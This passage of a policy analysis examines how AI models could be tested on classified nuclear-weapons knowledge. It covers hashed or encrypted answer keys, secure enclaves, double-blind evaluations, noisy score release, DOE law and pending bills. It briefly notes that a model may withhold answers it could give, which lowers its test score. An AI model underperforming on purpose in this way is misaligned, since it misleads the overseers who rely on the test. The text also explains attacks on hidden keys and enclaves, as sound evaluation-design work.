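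Hashing can also reject correct answers because they are written differently from the key. "100", "100°C" and "one hundred degrees" all have different hashes, so a program would count two of them as wrong. The test could tell the model to give a bare number rounded to the nearest whole degree, but an answer of 99.4 would then become 99 and fail. To accept 99, 100 and 101, the experts would have to publish three hashes, which gives a guesser three targets instead of one. An explanation of how something works can be worded correctly in more ways than any list of hashes could cover. Bricman therefore recommends questions with obscure but unambiguous answers, such as the standard name of a chemical. Few questions about weapon design are likely to fit, because numbers are too easy to guess and explanations have too many correct wordings.

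The questions stay readable, so they may reveal what the experts consider important. Bricman suggests mixing the sensitive questions with less sensitive ones, but this makes the score less informative. If only a tenth of the questions are sensitive, a model could score 90% while missing all of them, or 10% by getting only those right.

### Computing on hidden data

The owner of the key could instead keep the hashes private and take part in each comparison through secure computation, in which two or more parties calculate a result together while each keeps its data hidden from the others. Comparing two short strings this way is quick, and the owner can refuse to continue after an agreed number of comparisons. Grading an explanation is harder because it usually requires a language model, which would have to process the answer and the key without anyone being able to see them.

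Cryptographers have two main ways to run a language model on hidden data. With homomorphic encryption, a computer calculates directly on encrypted numbers and produces an encrypted result. With secret sharing, several computers each hold random-looking pieces of every number and exchange large amounts of data as they calculate. *A Graph-Based Analysis of Comparability, Scale, and Attribution in Private Transformer Inference* (Das, Azad and Saxena, 2026) reviewed 62 such systems. The largest model any of them had run had 13 billion parameters, far fewer than leading models have.

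Das and colleagues also estimated how long a model with 70 billion parameters would take to produce one token, which is a word or part of a word. Depending on the method, it would take between about two minutes and four hours. An answer of 500 tokens would therefore take between 16 hours and almost three months.

Specialized software is improving these figures. In *TurboFHE* (You, Yang and colleagues, 2026), the 8-billion-parameter model Llama-3-8B processed an encrypted prompt of 128 tokens in 94.5 seconds on one NVIDIA H100 chip, or 25.3 seconds on eight. These times cover only reading the question, not writing an answer. *Cerium* (2025) reports 43 seconds for a similar task on eight newer B200 chips, while one chip needed only 0.02 seconds without encryption. Encrypted computation is still impractical for a test with thousands of long answers.

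### Trusted hardware

A secure enclave costs far less. It is a protected part of a computer where the processor encrypts everything in memory with encryption keys that the computer's owner can't read. The processor also signs a fingerprint of the software it is running, and the chip's manufacturer vouches for the signature. A remote user can therefore check what the software will do with her data before sending it. To test a model's knowledge of nuclear weapons, the developer could send in the model, and a weapons laboratory could send in the questions, the answer key and a grading program. The enclave would release only the total score.

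In *Attestable Audits*, Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025) built a small version of this with a compressed copy of Llama-3.1-8B. Their enclave couldn't use a graphics chip, so the model ran on a slower processor and wrote fewer than two tokens a second. Generating 100,000 tokens cost $0.12 on an ordinary graphics chip, $2.61 on the slower processor without the enclave, and $5.80 inside the enclave.

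Newer graphics chips can run in a protected mode themselves. Chrapek, Copik and colleagues (2025), in *Confidential LLM Inference*, found that this mode reduced an H100's output by 4–8%. On B200 chips, Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, measured a speed loss of about 1–3%, including with a model of 229 billion parameters. The loss rose to 30–40% when the software was poorly configured. They did not test whether the protection works.

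Google DeepMind has already let outsiders test one of its models on secret questions in this way. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) announced the project in August, and *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) describes the technical details. Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, one of Google's smaller models, ran on a single H100 GPU in Google's cloud. AVERI, a research institute that audits AI, tested it on unused questions from the industry consortium MLCommons, on subjects including chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear hazards. Singapore's AI safety institute ran a separate test on harmful content.

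The non-profit OpenMined supplied the software that coordinated the tests. According to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, Google could not see the questions or the responses, and the evaluators could not see the model's weights. In 2024 Anthropic and the British government's AI safety institute had tried the same software, but only with an old public model and public data.

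The evaluators still had to trust Google to some extent. Some of the model's code was proprietary, so AVERI could not inspect all of it, and Google's own service checked the enclave's signature. Trask and colleagues found that legal agreements and code review were a bigger obstacle than the cost of computing.

The pilot hid the questions from the developer, but AVERI's staff decrypted the outputs and graded them. In a weapons test, uncleared staff couldn't do that. The grading program would have to run inside the enclave with the answer key, and only cleared people could read its marks to check its grading.

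An enclave may also be too weak to protect nuclear secrets. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) confirms that researchers extracted protected data by attacking the physical connection to a server's memory. AMD plans no fix because its design was never meant to stop physical attacks. A foreign intelligence service might gain physical access to a server in a commercial data centre. The government could put the enclave in one of its own secure buildings, but the developer would then have to send its model there, much as it does for an ordinary classified test.

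An outsider also needs to know that the developer tested the right model and reported the score honestly. The enclave's signature can help with both. A zero-knowledge proof could do so without special hardware. It is a mathematical way to convince someone that a statement is true without revealing anything else, such as the model's weights. These proofs are still very slow for large models. *DiFR* (2025) cites an extrapolation that, for a 13-billion-parameter model, proving a single 2,000-token answer would take about 18 days, after 23 days of preparation. *Seal, Then Sample* (2026) reports a method that needs less computation and checks only a random sample of the model's layers. Its tests include one run on a 70-billion-parameter model.

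### Releasing only a rough total

Suppose an uncleared evaluator has a model's 100 answers, and a laboratory tells her only that 40 are right. Bricman points out that someone in her position could change one answer and ask for a new total. If she replaces an answer with nonsense and the total falls to 39, the original answer was right. By repeating this for each question, she could learn which 40 answers were right.

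Rounding the total to the nearest ten would usually hide the change, but a one-mark drop from 45 to 44 would show, because the rounded total would fall from 50 to 40.

The laboratory could instead add a random number to each total. Suppose it draws this number from a bell curve centred on zero. With a standard deviation of 5, about two thirds of the reported totals would be within five marks of the truth, and 95% would be within about ten. More noise protects the individual answers better but makes the score less useful:

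| Standard deviation of the noise | 95% of reports fall within | Chance of judging one answer correctly from totals before and after a change | Chance that a model with 50 right answers appears better than one with 40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 mark | 2 marks | 64% | Nearly 100% |
| 5 marks | 10 marks | 53% | 92% |
| 20 marks | 39 marks | 51% | 64% |

The third column assumes that the answer was equally likely to be right or wrong beforehand, so 50% would be guesswork. Noise of 5 marks is a reasonable compromise in this example. It makes a single comparison almost useless to someone looking for secrets, but still usually ranks the better model first. The choice of 100 questions already causes a random error of about 5 marks, so adding the noise reduces precision about as much as dropping half the questions would.

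The protection weakens with repetition because random errors average out. If the evaluator could get 200 pairs of totals, each with one total from before the same change and one from after, her chance of judging that answer correctly would rise from 53% to 84%. The laboratory therefore has to blur the totals and limit how many it releases.

The trick works only for someone who can change individual answers. A developer that hands over a model and never sees the questions can't pick an answer to change. Releasing a total score is therefore much safer after a test like NNSA's than when someone submits her own list of answers.

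Adding noise to the reported score does little to hide which answers are correct when the score is very high. If an evaluator has the model's 100 answers and the laboratory reports a total of 95, she can infer that most of them are right, even if the true total is 88. Anyone with the transcripts can therefore learn the most from a noisy total when the model is most dangerous.

### How to confirm a warhead without seeing its design

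Arms control inspectors face a similar problem. A country that agrees to dismantle nuclear warheads has to show that they are real but won't let foreign inspectors see how they work. *A zero-knowledge protocol for nuclear warhead verification* (Glaser, Barak and Goldston, 2014) proposed a physical version of a zero-knowledge proof for this purpose.

The inspector needs one reference warhead that she believes is genuine, perhaps from a deployed missile of her choice. Neutrons passing through a warhead would form an image of its interior on the detectors behind it, much like an X-ray. To hide this image, the host country secretly preloads the detectors with its negative. For example, if 300 of 1,000 neutrons would get through at one point, the host preloads the detector there with 700 counts. After the exposure, every detector reads about 1,000, as if nothing had been in the way.

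A dishonest host might pair a fake warhead with a matching fake negative. To prevent this, the host prepares a set of detectors for each item, and the inspector decides at random which set to use with which item. If the fake's negative ends up on the reference warhead, the readings won't be flat. With one reference and one fake, the host has a 50% chance of passing one round and about a 3% chance of passing five in a row. Glaser (2015) puts the inspector's confidence at 95% after five rounds.

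Philippe, Goldston and colleagues (2016), in *A physical zero-knowledge object-comparison system for nuclear warhead verification*, tested the idea with aluminium and steel cubes in place of warheads. They compared a reference arrangement with an identical one and with four altered ones. The method could confirm a match without revealing the arrangement, and could detect significant differences. A mismatch left a pattern on the detectors, so a host who cheats also risks revealing information. The experiment supports the principle, but used only simple objects in a single orientation.

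Kemp, Danagoulian and colleagues developed the approach further by designing another proof system, described in *Physical cryptographic verification of nuclear warheads*. NNSA partly funded the work in *Experimental demonstration of an isotope-sensitive warhead verification technique using nuclear resonance fluorescence* (2017), and specialists at Sandia, one of its laboratories, reviewed the original proposal. The US nuclear weapons complex is evidently willing to consider such methods.

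The analogy with grading fails because the evaluator can already see the answer being checked. The inspector compares two closed objects, and learning that they match doesn't tell her what is inside either of them. An evaluator who has read a model's answer is more like an inspector holding a blueprint, who would have the secret design once she learned that the blueprint matched it. A zero-knowledge proof reveals only that a statement is true, but when the statement is "this figure is correct", the law protects that information too.

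The method would work better for a claim about the whole test, such as "the model scored above 60%", as long as the evaluator hadn't read the answers. She would still have no equivalent of the reference warhead. An inspector can choose a missile and reasonably assume that its warhead is real, but an uncleared evaluator has no independent way to check that the hidden key is right.

### Is a hidden key still Restricted Data?

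The legal definition of Restricted Data doesn't mention hashes or encryption, but classified matter includes anything that reveals classified information, so a hashed answer key could be classified even if it contains no readable answers. For a four-option question, someone with the key could find the answer in seconds by hashing each option and comparing the results, so DOE would probably treat that hash as classified. The status of a hash of a long, obscure answer is less clear, because only someone who has nearly worked out the answer is likely to guess it.

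Encryption gives the developer a stronger argument, since an encrypted answer key is useless without the means to decrypt it. The government sends classified messages over ordinary networks after encrypting them with approved equipment. But DOE headquarters doesn't accept encryption as a substitute for an approved network, so a company can't assume its own encryption would make an answer key safe to store or send.

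*Cryptographic Data Exchange for Nuclear Warheads* (2025) proposes a system for tracking warheads that uses commitments, which work like sealed envelopes. One common way to make a commitment is to hash the information together with a long random number that the owner keeps secret. Hashing an answer key this way would make it much safer, because nobody could check a guess without the number. But outsiders could then grade a model's answers only if the owner gave them the number, which would also let them check their own guesses. Any hash that lets outsiders grade answers by themselves has this weakness.

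Anyone who publishes a hashed answer key should get DOE's written approval first. If DOE later decided that the hashes revealed Restricted Data, every downloaded copy could count as a spill of classified information.

Even with that approval and a perfectly hidden key, the model's outputs and logs could contain Restricted Data. Outsiders couldn't find mistakes in the key, and the score would be too low if someone prompted the model badly or if the model withheld answers it could have given.

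## Who is shut out of classified grading, and what changes are proposed

Only people with access to Restricted Data can write or check an answer key for secret questions, even if an enclave or encryption hides the key from everyone else. The US government therefore largely decides whose models get a reliable grade. Anthropic is the only developer publicly known to have received such a grade on nuclear weapons, and it may have lost access to this grading when it broke with the government in 2026.

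### Who can't use the classified route

Small developers have no cleared staff and usually no contacts at the weapons laboratories. Money could be another obstacle. The U.S. Code's *Appropriate scoping of artificial intelligence research within the administration* limits NNSA's AI research spending to its own nuclear security missions. Checking whether a model could help someone build a bomb probably qualifies, but if it didn't, developers might have to pay. AGORA's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 3117*, a summary in a database of AI laws, describes a provision that lets outside bodies use NNSA's resources for a lasting national security AI programme only if they cover the full cost and don't interfere with the nuclear work.

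Open-weight developers, who publish their models' weights for anyone to download, could send NNSA a copy before publication, but they could use less of its advice. Anthropic's nuclear classifier works because conversations pass through Anthropic's servers. Someone who runs a downloaded model on her own computer can leave out such a classifier, so an open-weight developer could act on a bad result only by changing the model's training or by not publishing it.

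Foreign developers and institutes also face a legal barrier, because the United States shares Restricted Data with other governments only under formal agreements. Britain has had one since 1958, so its AI Security Institute might be able to receive some results through the British government. A private company abroad is in a worse position, although the US government can still test its model if the weights are public, without asking permission or telling the company what it found. NIST, which houses the Commerce Department's AI testing centre, says the centre evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese open-weight model, in April 2026.

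University and non-profit evaluators often have prompting skills that weapons specialists lack, but they can't see the secret questions. They also depend on publishing their work. The Commerce Department's centre has signed a research agreement with OpenMined, the non-profit that supplied the software for Google DeepMind's double-blind tests. The agreement could eventually help outsiders run tests on hidden questions, but someone with a clearance would still have to write the nuclear questions.

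### Executive Order 14409 and open-weight models

The government's new programme for testing hacking abilities has similar gaps. President Trump created it on 2 June 2026 with Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), which orders agencies to develop a classified benchmark for the "advanced cyber capabilities" of AI models. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides, after consulting other officials, whether a model is a "covered frontier model". Its developer may voluntarily give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, such as companies that run critical infrastructure. The order does not authorize any licensing requirement, and it does not exclude open-weight models.

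The exclusion appeared in the framework that officials wrote to carry out the order and previewed to leading AI companies on 4 August. That day, *White House AI Guidelines Exempt U.S. Open Models From Government Review* (Ramkumar, 2026), in The Wall Street Journal, reported that the framework covered only closed American models with state-of-the-art hacking abilities. Axios' *Scoop* (2026), published the same day, added that nothing in the framework should be read as restricting open models after release, and that many companies with less advanced systems would probably be left out too. *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) reported the exemption the next morning.

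Officials may since have changed their minds. Mitchell (2026), in *SCOOP*, reported on 5 August that they had told the industry they were considering adding open-weight models. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, still listed the framework's coverage as unknown in October because the White House had not published the framework. The August reports relied on unnamed sources but agreed with one another, so the version companies saw that month probably contained the exemption.

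The exemption applies to tests of hacking, and NNSA could still test an open-weight model for weapons knowledge under a separate arrangement. But a nuclear programme with the same exemption would leave out open-weight models, whose release is hardest to undo. If a closed model turns out to be dangerous, its developer can add a filter, retrain it or switch it off, but nobody can do that to copies that thousands of people have downloaded. Zhang and Henderson therefore consider federal guidance especially urgent for open models. Users can also remove a model's trained refusals or train it further on nuclear documents, so a good test would include modified versions.

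Testing an open-weight model after release could even do harm. If NNSA found that the model answered secret questions correctly and warned the public, weapons programmes would learn which model to download. If NNSA said nothing, ordinary users and other developers would remain unaware of the problem. Finding the problem before release would avoid this dilemma.

There are reasonable arguments for the exemption, but they are mainly arguments against blocking releases and are weaker against a voluntary test, from which the developer would at least learn what it was about to publish. Open weights let outside researchers study a model without its developer's permission. A 30-day wait could hurt a small company competing with foreign developers who don't wait, and holding back American models wouldn't stop a Chinese company from publishing an equally capable one.

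### Comparing hacking tests with nuclear tests

Critics of Executive Order 14409 object to how much it leaves to one official, the NSA director. The Federation of American Scientists says the director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, with no outside expert to catch mistakes. Developers may never learn the result, because the order requires agencies to share assessments only "as appropriate". Christopher Koopman, head of the Abundance Institute, a technology policy group, complained that developers can't opt out of having their models labelled (Breaking Defense, 2026).

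Others object to the secrecy of the framework. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reported in September that more than 25 organizations from left and right had asked the White House to publish it. The organizations argued that secrecy favours the large companies that have seen the framework over competitors that haven't. Neil Chilson, a colleague of Koopman's, told Mitchell that there might be good reasons to classify the benchmark but "no good reason to hide how the program works".

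The same criticisms apply to nuclear testing. NNSA's specialists write the questions and the answer key, mark the answers and decide what the developer may learn. NNSA's parent department decides what a cleared critic may publish about the results. NNSA could publish its procedures without revealing any answers. Developers would benefit from knowing who can apply, how long a test takes, how many specialists mark each answer and how to challenge a result.

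The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warns that a voluntary scheme will miss models if major developers decline to take part, if the criteria are too narrow or if the review is too short. A 30-day review could be long enough for a nuclear test if the questions were ready, but not if they had to be written from scratch. Axios reports that officials encouraged companies to submit models as close as possible to their release versions. Graders would be less likely to test a model that differed from the released one, but the developer would have little time to fix any problems they found.

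Outsiders can check an AI's hacking results much more easily than its nuclear weapons answers. Someone who doubts the NSA's judgement can run the model against her own practice network and see whether the attack gets in, but nobody outside a weapons programme can test a nuclear design. A software flaw also loses much of its value once users have installed the fix, so researchers can often publish the details later, whereas old nuclear designs stay useful. The born secret doctrine also doesn't apply to a hacker's private discovery.

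Other testers would therefore have a good chance of noticing if the NSA badly underestimated a model, but a mistake in NNSA's answer key could go unnoticed for years. Nuclear testing has a stronger case for secrecy than hacking tests do, and the same reason strengthens the case for a second cleared assessor.

### DOE guidance and an open door

Zhang and Henderson want the government to set clear thresholds for when a model raises Restricted Data questions, and to explain how developers should test for this. They also want a process that small developers can use. These tests would cover open models that may contain secrets and AI systems that could reconstruct secrets by doing research with tools.

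DOE could do much of this without a new law. It could name an office that accepts models and suspect transcripts, specify a secure way to deliver them, and say what happens to a company that comes forward. This would especially help an uncleared team that now has only a postal address for its questions.

Thresholds for review are harder to write. If DOE announced that a model needed review once it could solve a particular design problem, the announcement would reveal that the problem was important. A vague threshold, such as "advanced knowledge of weapons", would reveal nothing, but developers wouldn't know whether their models needed review. DOE could instead base the threshold on the amount of computing power used in training, which would reveal no secrets. But better methods can produce a more capable model from the same computing power, so a fixed limit would gradually miss more of the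 models that need review.

Letting any developer submit models could also bring in more than the specialists can test. Suppose 40 developers each submit three models a year, and one team needs two weeks per model. The 120 tests would take 240 weeks, or nearly five teams working all year. DOE could begin with an unclassified test and turn away models that do badly, but that test would have to be harder than NuclearQAv2. Shorter tests would shorten the queue but leave less time to find the best a model can do.

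### Protection for evaluators who report suspect outputs

An uncleared evaluator who finds an answer that may contain Restricted Data may be breaking the law by keeping it, and may look guilty if she deletes it. Congress or the Justice Department could promise not to prosecute people who stop the test, limit access to the text and promptly offer it to DOE. The Justice Department has had a comparable policy for computer security since 2022, when it told federal prosecutors not to charge people for good-faith security research under the main federal hacking law.

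Prosecutors would give up little under the promise, because an evaluator with no hostile purpose is already hard to convict of acquiring Restricted Data. The promise could still affect whether companies run weapons tests, because their lawyers may advise against any testing if nobody can tell them what happens after a model answers correctly.

The main objection to protecting good-faith researchers is that a spy could use the protection as cover. He could extract a hundred answers, hand in one and claim to be a researcher. A narrow definition of good faith would help, and an amendment that Representative Bob Latta submitted to the House Rules Committee in June 2026 contains possible wording. Its definition of an AI "security purpose" includes testing whether AI could substantially help someone develop a nuclear weapon, and it treats a purpose as exclusive only if no more than an "insubstantial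 part" of the use serves another aim. But a court would still have to decide what the person intended.

Protection also shouldn't let evaluators use DOE to check whether a model's answers are correct. DOE would have to give the same reply and handling instructions for every submission on a given question, right or wrong, at least until it had secured all the copies. The government would still learn what the model can write, though evaluators would get little information from the exchange.

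### Clearances and federally funded assessors

The government could clear a few experts from universities and non-profits. One precedent is JASON, a group of mostly academic scientists who have advised the government on classified subjects, including nuclear weapons, since 1960. Cleared outsiders could look for errors in NNSA's answer key and help its specialists prompt models well.

They could do little for their own institutions, though. A cleared professor couldn't share the key with her students, keep it in her office or publish her criticisms without review. Her access would also depend on the officials whose work she was checking, which could make her reluctant to criticize them. And her clearance wouldn't entitle a small developer to a test.

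In an October 2026 proposal written by Mingyan (Iris) Liu, the Federation of American Scientists recommends that the Department of Defense appoint federally funded research and development centres as independent assessors for the hacking tests. These centres do long-term research for the government, usually under the management of a university, non-profit or company. Liu suggests centres such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute. They already have secure facilities and technical staff, and because their agreements restrict outside work, they don't depend on money from the developers they would assess. Federal agencies would still make the final decision.

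Liu accepts that another assessor would add time and cost, but considers this manageable because the centres already work for the Department of Defense. The cost would probably be higher for testing AI on nuclear weapons topics, because the centres she names specialize in computing and security, and their staff would need weapons expertise and the right access to Restricted Data.

Los Alamos, Livermore and Sandia are also federally funded centres, and they have both. They do not depend on the developers for money, but they are not independent of NNSA, which sponsors them. Some also work closely with developers. Los Alamos, for example, runs OpenAI's models on Venado, so it may not be the best laboratory to grade those models by itself. NNSA could have one laboratory write the answer key and another check it and mark the answers. This would require no new institution and would catch many individual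 mistakes, though not the gaps in knowledge that the laboratories share.

### Narrowing the born secret doctrine

Zhang and Henderson also question whether restricting information is still the right approach. They argue that if ordinary people can use models that reconstruct nuclear secrets, the government should perhaps concentrate on later stages instead. For nuclear weapons, that would presumably mean guarding fissile material and watching for people who try to buy the necessary equipment.

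Congress could limit Restricted Data to information that comes from the government, a limit that already applies to most other classified information. An uncleared team could then read, keep and discuss its model's outputs, unless the information in them came from a leak. The change would remove much of the legal uncertainty from open testing.

But the change wouldn't give the team a grade. The government's own weapons data would stay secret, so the answer key would too, and a cleared expert still couldn't confirm an answer. The change would also let anyone publish a correct new design before officials had seen it. Congress made the category so broad to prevent that, and the danger is greater if a model can produce new designs quickly.

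DOE could instead declassify old information, which evaluators could then use in open tests. If that let an evaluator grade 70% of a full list of questions rather than 60%, the uncertainty about a model's overall accuracy would shrink from 40 percentage points to 30. But the released answers would be public, and models would soon learn them from the web. A good score on those questions would then be weak evidence of what a model can work out by itself.

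Old information can also be more useful than new information to a country trying to build its first bomb, which has little use for the latest refinements and may find a simpler early design easier to copy. DOE can't in practice take back a published fact, so mistakes would be permanent. The most promising candidates for release are probably facts that are already widely known and add little to anyone's ability to build a weapon. Releasing those would simplify handling rules but do less to fill the gaps in open tests.

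### Whether states can regulate nuclear information from AI

States might try to act if the federal government leaves these gaps open. In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have made developers of certain advanced models liable for critical harms, including mass casualties from nuclear weapons. The governor vetoed it. Zhang and Henderson argue that federal law might have overridden the bill's nuclear provisions anyway through field preemption. Under that doctrine, if Congress regulates a subject so thoroughly that it leaves no room for the states, a state rule is invalid even when it doesn't contradict a federal one.

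There is a good case against any state law that tried to control nuclear secrets directly. The Atomic Energy Act already sets out which information is secret, who may see it and how disclosure is punished. A state that made its own list of forbidden nuclear facts would interfere with the federal rules, and its officials couldn't lawfully read most of what they were regulating.

The argument is weaker against liability for harm. Zhang and Henderson rely partly on the absence of a savings clause, a provision that preserves state law. Yet section 274 of the Act preserves the states' power to regulate activities for purposes other than protection against radiation hazards. In *Silkwood v. Kerr-McGee* (1984), the Supreme Court also allowed punitive damages under state law for plutonium contamination, although it accepted that the federal government controlled nuclear safety regulation. A court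 might similarly see a law like SB 1047 as compensating for an injury rather than regulating secrets. No court appears to have decided the question for AI.

California's disclosure law, SB 53, looks safer because it doesn't prescribe what a model may write about weapons. But the state couldn't use it to force a developer to publish classified results from NNSA.

Congress could settle much of this by explicitly overriding state AI laws. A June 2026 draft of the Great American AI Act would restrict state regulation, and the advocacy group Public Citizen called it a "disastrous proposal", according to Gizmodo. Under the text posted by Rep. Trahan's office, licensed independent bodies would also audit the largest developers' risk management. Without access to Restricted Data, those auditors could check whether a developer had arranged to have its AI tested on nuclear topics, but not whether the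 answers were graded correctly.

### Bills for a permanent DOE testing programme

Two bills would give DOE a standing programme to test advanced AI. The ATOMIC Act fits the nuclear problem better. Representatives Celeste Maloy, a Republican, and Sara Jacobs, a Democrat, introduced it on 27 July 2026 (U.S. Congress, *AI Threat Output and Monitoring Incident Containment Act*, 2026). The laboratories would test models for nuclear risks for seven years, and DOE would report to Congress annually, starting after the first year. *Reps. Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy Introduces the ATOMIC Act* (Rep. Sara Jacobs's office, 2026) describes a bill that would apply only to developers that have invested at least $2 billion in AI over the previous five years. These developers would have to give the laboratories secure access and technical information.

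Generating Restricted Data is by itself one of several kinds of "AI nuclear incident" listed in the bill, according to the Deseret News (2026). Someone with access to the correct answers would have to decide whether an output qualified, so the bill would in effect require classified grading. But a count of such incidents could mislead Congress, because an old secret of little use to anyone would count as much as a workable design. The laboratories would also need to report how serious the outputs were.

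The Deseret News also reports that a developer could qualify as covered through the amount of computing power it uses in training. It gives the threshold for advanced AI as 10^26 operations "per second", probably a mistake for total operations. Either way, most small developers would remain outside the programme. Andrew Caprio, an aide to Maloy, defended this by arguing that many smaller companies train their models on the answers of larger companies' models, so testing the large models would effectively test the small ones too. He gave the Chinese company DeepSeek as an example.

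That is a weak reason to leave them out. A smaller model might lack some of the information the larger one contained, but its developer could add nuclear documents, give it different tools or omit the safeguards. The Commerce Department's centre evidently thought a DeepSeek model was worth testing separately.

The ATOMIC Act has made little progress. ExchangeMonitor's *Bill to direct NNSA to establish AI program reaches House committee* (2026) reported in July that the bill was before the House Science, Space and Technology Committee. The American Institute of Physics' tracking page, *AI Threat Output and Monitoring Incident Containment Act of 2026* (2026), lists the bill's introduction as the only action and Jacobs as the only cosponsor.

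In September 2025, Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal proposed a broader programme in S. 2938, a bill that would have DOE test advanced AI for many dangers, including loss of human control. The text published by the U.S. Congress would require developers to take part and to hand over their code and training data on request. FedScoop reports that DOE could also ask for the weights, and that it would send Congress a yearly plan for federal oversight. Mandatory participation would fix the main weakness of a voluntary scheme, but it would also give DOE a large collection of valuable models to protect. Policy Soup's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025) lists the bill as still with the Senate Commerce Committee. A 2026 draft from Sen. Blackburn's office includes an evaluation programme under the same name.

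Both numbered bills will lapse if Congress doesn't pass them before its current term ends on 3 January 2027. Their sponsors could reintroduce them and add a way for developers below the size limit to ask for a test, which neither bill appears to offer.
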